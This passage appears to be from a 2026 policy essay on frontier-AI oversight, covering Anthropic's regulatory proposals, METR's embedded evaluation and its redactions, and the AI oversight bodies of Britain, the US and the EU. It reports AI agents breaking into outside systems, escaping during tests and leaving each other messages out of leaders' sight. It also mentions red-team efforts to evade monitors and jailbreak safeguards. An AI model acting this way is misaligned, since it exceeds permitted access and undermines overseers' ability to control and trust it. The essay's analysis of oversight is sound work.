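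The five principles Anthropic's CEO published on November 30 are stricter. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that companies would assess a new frontier model's risks when they began to train it or use it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models. The government could block training, internal use and release through an administrative process designed to prevent arbitrary decisions.

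| Proposal | Whom it binds | Who judges | Extra cost to Anthropic | What Anthropic already did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June framework | Large developers of models above 10²⁵ operations | An evaluator the lab hires, then government | Fines tied to revenue, and possible bans | Published its safety framework, test results and risk reports |
| October draft | Frontier developers | A self-certified evaluator, then a court | Smaller, since bans would be hard to get and some state laws would lapse | Worked with outside evaluators |
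| November principles | All frontier companies | Government or evaluators it licenses | Larger, since government could stop training and slow the whole field | Began admitting embedded evaluators, and waited 14 days before using a new model to improve others |

Anthropic has also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and the model's alignment. The delay presumably hurts its business somewhat, although investors may like a company that looks careful.

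### Critics who want opposite things

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". According to Olson, Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley have pointed out several times that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs could preserve their lead. Gavin Baker, another investor, thought that Amodei was sincere but that his September plan would be good for Anthropic's business in the long term. They conclude that there should be fewer rules.

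This is Stigler's argument, and it applies best to pacing. When four leading companies support a slowdown, as they did in September, an economist would suspect a cartel. But fewer rules also suit part of the industry. Nvidia, for instance, sells chips to almost everyone who trains models, so slower progress would probably hurt it. Carpenter calls it corrosive capture when an industry keeps away regulation that the public needs. For a similar reason, Wei and colleagues question whether some corporate complaints about capture are sincere.

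Other critics want strong rules, but not from the AI companies. Karpf complains that Amodei's proposals would have the government require what Anthropic already does. He cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the commission could use its existing powers far more aggressively to hold AI companies liable for harm. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Tom Wheeler, who once led the Federal Communications Commission, has long argued for a specialist agency to oversee digital companies. The journalist Brian Merchant is suspicious of the warnings themselves, and argued in 2023 that talk of an AI apocalypse helps companies sell AI.

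Khan's approach has the advantage that the labs would have no part in writing the rules. It suits harms like fraud, which existing law already covers and officials can punish afterwards. It is much less suited to catastrophes, because a fine would come too late. Preventing a catastrophe requires new tests, and the people who write them will need information from the labs, even if they work for an agency that Wheeler would approve of.

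Anthropic's reply addresses both its motives and the content of regulation. Amodei wrote in September that the company had kept asking for regulation even though people accused it of hype, "doomerism" or capture. In 2025 he told Sacks that start-ups are important customers of Anthropic and that California's law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. In his November essay, he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that broke ranks could endanger the public.

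The exemption is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups. It doesn't address Gurley's worry about the lead over other large labs, or Karpf's about who writes the rules. Anthropic also said in June that it would put substantial money behind its proposals, and most of its critics can't match that spending.

By Carpenter and Moss's standard, none of these proposals can be capture yet, because none of them is law. Calling them capture is a prediction about what they would do if enacted. The October draft provides some support for that prediction, but the November principles would give government more power over Anthropic than it has today.

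### Tests for any proposal

A company can sincerely want a rule that also helps it, so looking for a selfish motive seldom settles anything. These questions are more useful:

1. **What would someone with no stake have proposed?** It helps to write this down before reading the company's draft. The FRONTIER Act is a rough substitute in Anthropic's case, although its sponsors presumably heard from lobbyists too.
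2. **Which parts would a selfish company have left out?** A duty to publish documents that the company already publishes tells us little, because a sincere company and a selfish one would both propose it. Letting government halt the company's own training tells us more. Pacing is ambiguous, because it costs the leading lab sales but protects its lead.
3. **Who can stop the company, and where do they get their information?** Under the October draft, the Commerce Department might have had to rely on an evaluator whom the lab had chosen and paid.
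4. **Which existing powers would disappear?** A bill can create a new regulator and still reduce the total amount of oversight, if it overrides state laws and stops other agencies from acting.
5. **Can officials tighten the rule later?** If only Congress can change a standard, the people who wrote the first version may control it for years.
6. **Does the company ask for the same thing in private?** Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive behind closed doors. Outsiders can rarely check this, but the leak let them compare Anthropic's June framework with the text it was giving to Congress.
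7. **Who gains if the proposal fails?** Opponents of a rule have interests as well. An investor who warns that licensing would entrench the big labs may be right, but he may also own shares in a company that would need a licence.

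## Evaluators inside the labs and what would make them independent

A government with the power to block dangerous models would still need somebody to find out which models are dangerous. Much of that work now falls to outside evaluators, who examine a lab's models or safety practices but are not on its payroll. The best known is METR, a non-profit whose researchers helped investigate OpenAI's July incident. *Updates*, its dated list of work, shows that in 2026 METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol before their release and reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on its own risks. One METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Later, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, with similar results.

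### From public models to internal records

Anyone with an account can test what customers could do with a public model, but not the stronger models that a lab uses internally, some of which it may never release. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, counts the date on which a model became available to most Anthropic staff among the most useful facts METR obtained there. Once staff have a model, it can help build its successor while the public still sees the previous generation.

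Internal documents let an evaluator compare what a lab says in public with what it believes. Interviews with staff help clear up misunderstandings. Access to working systems lets an evaluator check whether a safeguard works as documented.

An evaluator can have extensive access of one kind and none of another. In a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. At Anthropic that autumn, METR saw internal test scores and training metrics and could question the researchers who understood them. But Brinsa reports that METR neither requested nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, so it had to trust Anthropic's scores.

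### What Anthropic promised

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access", and said Anthropic would do so even if the others didn't. These embedded evaluators would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trains them (quoted in SE Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

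Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started receiving this access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked. Evaluators would need expertise and independence, and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

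Anthropic justified the arrangement by saying that it can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of the information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this information on the public's behalf and share evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic hoped this would close the gap between what it and the evaluators know about its systems. Closing it would remove much of the information asymmetry that makes the labs' competence claims persuasive.

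METR's largest project at Anthropic ran from August 12, before Amodei's essay, to October 29, two weeks after the announcement, so it only partly tests employee-like access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, who held about 15 interviews over 11 weeks, for a total of roughly 28 person-weeks. An INPO team of 20 spends about 40 person-weeks on each visit to a nuclear plant, so METR's effort was quite small for a company with thousands of employees, although it examined a single question.

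METR's access exceeded its expectations, according to Brinsa, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems.

### Who could change the reports

METR published three reports on Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Two review parts of a 186-page risk report that Anthropic had released in August. The first, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out on October 20 and covers the danger that a model might act against its developers' intentions when a lot is at stake. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had just raised its rating of this danger from "very low" to "low". The second, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in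 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came out on November 5 and covers AI taking over AI research. The same day, METR published its own study of how much faster that research had become, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* explains that, for the spring pilot, METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company could then approve what non-public evidence METR disclosed in the public report.

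| METR's report | What METR worked from | What the companies could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies, February to March | Internal models and non-public evidence | Approve the non-public evidence, with no editorial control | METR noted in the report where missing evidence was important |
| Misalignment review, October 20 | Anthropic's internal risk report alone | Veto publication or redact any part | Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after its feedback |
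| Automated research review, November 5 | The private risk report and extensive other internal data | Redact non-public information | METR described every redaction that was important to its conclusions |
| Assessment of research speed, November 5 | Internal data and interviews | Redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text, but a veto can still affect what people write because they know about it from the start. The team had agreed to these terms before the October announcement and called its review relatively lightweight. Under the terms for the November reports, METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended on it. This is an improvement because readers can at least see where the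 gaps are.

### Twice as fast

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the old rate. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, and they were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

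The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. After October 2025, this score rose about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But other choices of analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers reduces the estimate to 1.4. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. This is sensible, because a researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run.

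METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how to describe the speed-up. According to Brinsa, the public version of the August report said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

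A doubling matters because Anthropic's safety framework uses it as a trigger. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. She concluded from that version that Anthropic had already met the threshold, while Anthropic had just told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" it. When an estimate is this close, small choices of method and wording can decide whether a lab is above or below the threshold. In August, Anthropic made those choices itself for the public version, and outsiders learned how close the estimate was only because METR had read the private one.

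### What readers have to take on trust

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed, so METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the missing material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would help show whether the acceleration can continue. METR did not endorse Anthropic's reason, and wrote that the redactions left readers relying on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

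Anthropic has conceded much of this. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees its safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. When a committee of the British House of Commons later asked about the redactions, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that withholding them "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continued to assess.

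The reason is better than a simple wish for secrecy, because publishing a recipe for speeding up AI research would be reckless if the research is already moving dangerously fast. But the most convincing evidence that a technique speeds up research will often reveal the technique, so withholding the technique tends to remove the evidence an evaluator most needs to show. It is also a weaker reason for refusing a parliamentary committee, which could have read the material in private. INPO's grades were secret too, but at least the operators' insurer could see them. Mowshowitz is willing to accept the redactions to get the report, but wants Congress to subpoena the full version.

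### Can METR be independent of Anthropic?

Gyges, who wrote in September, before the announcement and the reports, thinks METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. The essay's most serious objection is about friendships. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

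METR's funding is another concern. METR refuses cash from the labs but accepts free tokens, the units in which labs sell use of their models, and Gyges values these in the millions of dollars. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding through a RAND Corporation programme to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

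The remaining objections are about power. METR has told the press it has about 35 employees, and Gyges believes only a tiny fraction of them evaluate models. They can't watch everything a company of Anthropic's size does, and Anthropic can end their access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't expel its supervisor. Dave Karpf doubts the September plan partly because of the pay gap between evaluators and the people they would be checking. KPMG's stolen inspection lists show the risk of relying on inspectors who hope to join the firms they inspect.

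Gyges has a strong case that METR lacks what accountants call independence in appearance. Independence in fact is a separate question, and METR's conduct provides some evidence on it. In May, METR (2026) published a review that criticised the rigour of Anthropic's argument about automated research, then published an update that took account of planned corrections. In November it contradicted Anthropic about the early-warning threshold, which it could easily have left out if it only wanted to please its hosts.

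The headline finding is weaker evidence of independence. Faster progress may alarm the public, but it could also appeal to investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. The finding also supported Amodei's call for pacing. But Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected much acceleration, which makes it less likely that they were looking for a result that suited the company.

METR has also become less dependent on any single donor. It says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. If the RAND money was part of this, it made up about a seventh. More money can pay for more staff, but most people who know how frontier models work are current or former lab employees, and training others takes time. An accounting firm would look more independent, but few accountants could tell whether a rising test score reflects faster research or a change in the tests.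 Gyges suggests having accountants review METR for conflicts of interest and publish the result. This would suit their skills better and cost little, and METR has little reason to refuse.

Friendships between evaluators and lab staff are also a weaker objection than they seem. Many of INPO's inspectors come from the industry and presumably know the people they inspect. This works for INPO because it is backed by a regulator and an insurer. METR has neither, so its readers have to rely more on the character of its staff.

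Even an evaluator with no power over a company can prompt it to check its own records more carefully. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its models had got into real outside systems during tests, and found three. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, though they might have found it anyway. It contained another break-in. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

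Deep access creates a security risk, because an evaluator that holds several labs' secrets is an attractive target. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Labs can reasonably ask evaluators to meet high security standards, but a lab could also use security as an excuse to limit scrutiny.

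### Evaluators at the other labs

The other large American labs have all given outsiders some access. METR says it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic, and that they have provided access and tokens. OpenAI has gone furthest after Anthropic, by letting outsiders investigate the July incident and attack its monitoring systems. Altman has promised permanent, employee-level access. The White House accord commits its signatories to working with outside evaluators.

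Most of these were separate projects with agreed questions and an end date, which suits a specific problem. An evaluator who stays can notice a problem that nobody thought to ask about, such as agents leaving each other messages in May. But an evaluator who spends years in a company's offices may come to see things as its staff do, which is how Kwak described cultural capture. Rotating evaluators would help if there were enough of them.

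### Ways to strengthen the evaluators' position

The term "independent assessment" is hard for readers to interpret because it can mean almost anything, from three people reading a document to a long stay with access to everything. Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, and colleagues proposed a scale to address this in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). Auditors would use deep, secure access to non-public information to verify a lab's safety claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. Each audit would have one of four assurance levels, ranging from audits of particular systems over a limited period to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

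METR's autumn work would presumably fall towards the lower end, because it lasted 11 weeks and Anthropic could turn down requests. Readers can use such a scale to judge how much confidence an audit deserves, much as audit firms' clients could learn something useful from a peer review's grade. But the scale doesn't give the auditor any power to demand a higher level, so a lab could choose the lowest one and advertise it.

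Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that there is enough to audit yet. She argues that labs' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the danger. She thinks evaluators should first produce evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other labs could then copy safeguards that work, and scientists outside the industry could help set standards. Published evidence would also let outsiders judge the evaluators, and make it harder for labs to get away with hiring friendly ones. She accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. Six weeks later, her own employer had to leave out most of its best evidence, so her standard will be hard to meet on the questions that labs consider most sensitive.

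The licensed private regulators that Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed in *Regulatory Markets* would have legal backing. Every lab would have to hire one, but it could choose which one and might replace a harsh regulator, as audit firms tended to do with their peer reviewers. The proposal relies on the government to withdraw licences from regulators that don't achieve the outcomes it has set. This should work for harms that happen often enough to be counted, but if the harm is a rare catastrophe, a lax regulator could keep a perfect record for years.

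*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify labs. Certified labs would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This protection would give labs a reason to join without Congress forcing them to, and the private bodies could update their standards faster than a legislature could.

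The legal protection is also the proposal's main weakness, as the earlier example with made-up numbers illustrates. A developer that bears half the harm releases only the safer models, which is worth 4 to society. Suppose a certificate cuts its share of the harm to 20%, and the certifier judges models correctly 80% of the time. The developer still releases every safer model, certified or not. But it also releases the fifth of the riskier models that the certifier passes by mistake, and the value falls to 4 − (0.5 × 0.2 × 20) = 2. The example leaves out what a lab might learn from its certifier, and the proposal would protect labs only from claims over misuse. Still, a certificate that reduces liability has to come from a very accurate certifier, and certifiers who compete for customers have a reason to be lenient.

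Some of these problems have simpler remedies. A law could require labs to admit embedded evaluators, as Amodei himself now proposes. A levy on the labs could pay for evaluators through a central fund, like the one that helped make auditors more truthful in an experiment in Gujarat. Random assignment, the other main part of that experiment, would be difficult for now because a specialist in biological risk can't take METR's place and some jobs may have only one or two qualified candidates.

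### Scoring the present arrangement

These scores apply to METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026. A score of 0 means the arrangement offers no protection against the lab's influence, and 3 means it protects about as well as the best of the older systems in accounting, nuclear power or Gujarat.

| Feature | Score | Reason | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | 0 | Anthropic chose METR and is choosing the other evaluators | A public body that picks evaluators from an approved list |
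| Payment | 2 | METR takes no cash from labs, but it accepts free tokens, and some of its funding has links to Anthropic's investors | A levy on all labs, paid into a central fund |
| Access | 2 | METR saw unreleased models' scores and internal data and questioned staff, but Anthropic could refuse requests | A legal right to records, staff and unreleased models |
| Publication | 1 | METR controls its conclusions and can disclose redactions, but most of its best evidence is missing | An official body or committee that can read the full report in confidence |
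| Consequences | 1 | METR's criticism can embarrass Anthropic and prompt corrections, but METR can't delay a model or impose a penalty | A regulator that must respond to serious findings and can halt training or release |

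## How governments build or lose technical competence over AI

METR can report that a lab has probably crossed a danger threshold, but it can't make the lab do anything about it. A government could, if it had people who understand frontier models, access to the models and records those people need to assess, and the legal power to act. It can have any of these without the others. An engineer who left OpenAI for a ministry last month understands the models but can no longer see OpenAI's new ones. An inspector allowed into OpenAI's offices may not recognise the evidence there, and a minister may be able to ban a model without knowing whether it is dangerous.

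Governments have built technical competence and power over AI in different orders. Britain hired people and negotiated access but gave them no power. The European Union passed a law with strong powers but still has too few people to use them. In 2026 the United States began holding back models without a law that clearly authorized it.

### Britain hired the people first

Britain's AI Security Institute originated in a 2023 meeting between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis. Sunak recalls that the pace of AI development had surprised even the three executives. He announced the institute that November, and in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) he explains that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

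By May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute had roughly 100 employees and £360 million (about $480 million) in government funding. It lists senior former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind among its people. DSIT, the government department responsible for it, reports that the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

The institute's testers have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have examined. They got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtained hacking tips in about six hours. They report such results to the company, which tries to fix the problem, so it's hard to know how many the companies would have published on their own.

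Outside testing mattered more in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too good at hacking to release. Most people had only Anthropic's word for that. The institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos, and it published its own findings six days after the announcement.

The institute has narrower access than METR had at Anthropic, because companies don't tell its researchers how they train their models. It also has no regulatory power, so its role is advisory in Abbott's terms, and a company that disliked its findings could presumably stop cooperating. The institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, so the public can't fully judge its work.

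### The American centre has little money and a second mission

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its name has been changed to include "Super Intelligence", the term President Trump ordered federal agencies to use from September 29. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its job as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.

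The American institute is smaller than the British one and has far less money. Congress gave it $10 million, according to House members (2026) who wrote to their colleagues about its funding. IFP, a think tank, puts the American institute's operating budget at $15 million and considers that too little for its tasks. Even spread over eight years, the British institute's money would come to $60 million a year. $10 million would cover 51 salaries at the British institute's normal pay ceiling of about $195,000 and leave nothing for computing.

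The White House's 2027 budget request would raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million, according to NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026). FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, who wants to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year.

The centre also has to defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and help ensure American dominance of international standards. This gives its staff a reason to be harder on Chinese models than on American ones. The conflict is milder than the Atomic Energy Commission's, since the centre builds no models and can't approve or refuse any.

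In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that the centre had received orders to stop publishing its test findings. The centre lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released that month, so any ban may not cover foreign models. Because anyone can download GLM-5.2, the centre could test it without Z.ai's permission and publish findings the company might have preferred to leave out, whereas it needs permission to test an unreleased American model.

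### Europe wrote the powers first

The European Commission's AI Office has enforced the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, sets out how its powers escalate:

1. The office can demand technical documents and other information from any developer.
2. If these aren't enough, or if the office's scientific panel warns of a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including source code.
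3. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the developer to fix the problem, restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Before taking stronger steps, the office may hold a formal dialogue with the developer, and the Commission can make any promises the developer makes there legally binding.

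The office has a small staff for these powers. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), it has 145 staff, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed adding 38 staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

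The scientific panel of 60 independent experts makes up for some of this by letting the office use specialists it couldn't employ full-time. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announced a lead scientific adviser, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, and a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers to report violations. Employees like the two who warned OpenAI's executives about monitoring could now write to the Commission as well.

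The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, only three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October the Commission disclosed that it had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had broken into other organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

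Formal investigations could follow in December or January. But the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies in early December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The replies have therefore not yet given the public any information that the labs had withheld.

The office's powers may also be too narrow. The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers were disputing whether the law applied. Officials might argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their own research. If that argument fails, the office would have little authority over a lab's strongest models while they are running inside the company and nobody outside can see them.

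| | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISI, now CAISSI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | About 100 | Fewer than the British institute | 145, including 38 on AI safety, plus a panel of 60 outside experts |
| Money | £360 million of government backing | $10 million to $15 million a year, depending on who is counting | 38 more posts depend on the 2027 budget |
| Access | Voluntary, and without details of training | Voluntary agreements | A legal right to documents, models and source code |
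| Power over a model | None | None | Fines, restrictions, withdrawal and recall |
| A result from outside the labs | Got past OpenAI's safeguards in about six hours | An assessment of China's GLM-5.2 | None yet |

### Licensing without a licensing law

The American government's power over models has come from other agencies and from officials' case-by-case decisions. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and security. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order directed the national security agencies to build a classified test of how well a model can hack, and then a scheme for developers to volunteer their unreleased models for review.

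Under the executive order described in Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, the government would get up to 30 days to assess a model before the developer shared it with trusted partners. The public usually gets access after the partners, so the full delay could be longer. An earlier version of the order had allowed 90 days.

Nothing in Trump's order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", a phrase quoted in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that Trump couldn't lawfully have imposed licensing by order anyway without an existing law to base it on or a new one from Congress, and that the courts would quickly have stopped him if he had tried.

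Ten days later, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models by using export controls, which normally limit what foreigners can obtain. The Brennan Center (2026) called the resulting ban on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5, "chaotic". Anthropic presumably couldn't separate its foreign users from its American ones at short notice. The models returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

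Lee (2026) points out in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that for two weeks it was unclear whether officials had singled out Anthropic. Then OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a small number of customers the government had vetted. OpenAI said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default" (quoted in RANE, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

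The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that the order had set up compulsory pre-approval under another name. The Center for American Progress, which disagrees with the foundation about much else, reached the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), which called the framework "voluntary" in name only. The center also reported that the government had finished the framework in early August but kept the text secret.

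"Licensing" seems a fair description of the effect, because although OpenAI could in theory have refused, it had just watched the government remove a competitor's best products. But the word is too generous if it suggests a process like medical licensing, where a doctor can look up the requirements and appeal a refusal. Axios' *AI+ Government* described a series of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. In June the government's choices bound two companies in practice, but its authority to make them was doubtful.

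### An accord that leaves the labs in charge

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Under the accord, each company that trains frontier models should have four layers of control:

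1. Staff monitor the model's abilities, and whether it behaves as intended, during training and use. They also make sure it doesn't get into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. Another internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that problems get fixed.

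This is a sensible way to organise a company. It might have helped at OpenAI in the early summer, when one team knew about the agents' message board but the leaders handling the crisis did not. But, as in accounting before 2002, the reports go to the company's own directors and no regulator inspects the auditor. The accord creates no new legal requirements. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and left open the possibility that some of this might eventually become law.

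The signatories and the White House interpreted the accord differently. Amodei called it only "a start", as Basu reported, while David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The administration had blocked models in June, so its praise for self-policing in September is odd. One explanation is that the security agencies never stopped intervening. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the National Security Agency's (NSA's) role to "a secret regulatory regime".

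If that is right, the United States has settled who governs AI safety differently in two of Abbott's arenas. In public opinion, the labs police themselves, while in the workplace, officials sometimes overrule them. Neither arrangement has much basis in the legal arena.

### The NSA and the labs' code-breaking research

The NSA makes and breaks codes for the US government, and VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the strongest models thoroughly. In the dispute over cryptography, the labs therefore faced an agency that could also claim technical competence.

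Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption, which keeps bank payments and private messages secret. The companies hadn't broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. According to VandeHei, the administration asked them to pause this work, partly for fear that China might steal it. It's unclear whether all three did.

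On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, consulted it closely about what to disclose, and restricted access to the findings. They were also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. The statement announces no pause and cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

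Weaknesses in mathematics exist whether or not anybody looks for them, so finding them early gives defenders time. But a lab that finds one also creates something worth stealing, and attackers could use it before defenders finish replacing much of the world's software. The labs know more than the NSA about what their next model will be able to do, though the NSA probably knows more about foreign spies.

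The NSA isn't a neutral judge, though, because it reads other countries' messages and may want some weaknesses to stay secret. The labs also have an interest, since a pause would limit what they can do with their own models.

The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI code-breaking work* describes possible rules that would go further than a request, including security clearances for people who do sensitive cryptography research and limits on commercial users' ability to look for weaknesses with AI. A clearance would work much like a medical licence and give the state something close to full jurisdiction over this one field, because the government would decide who may do the work and could end someone's career in it.

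### Can government match the labs' pay and speed?

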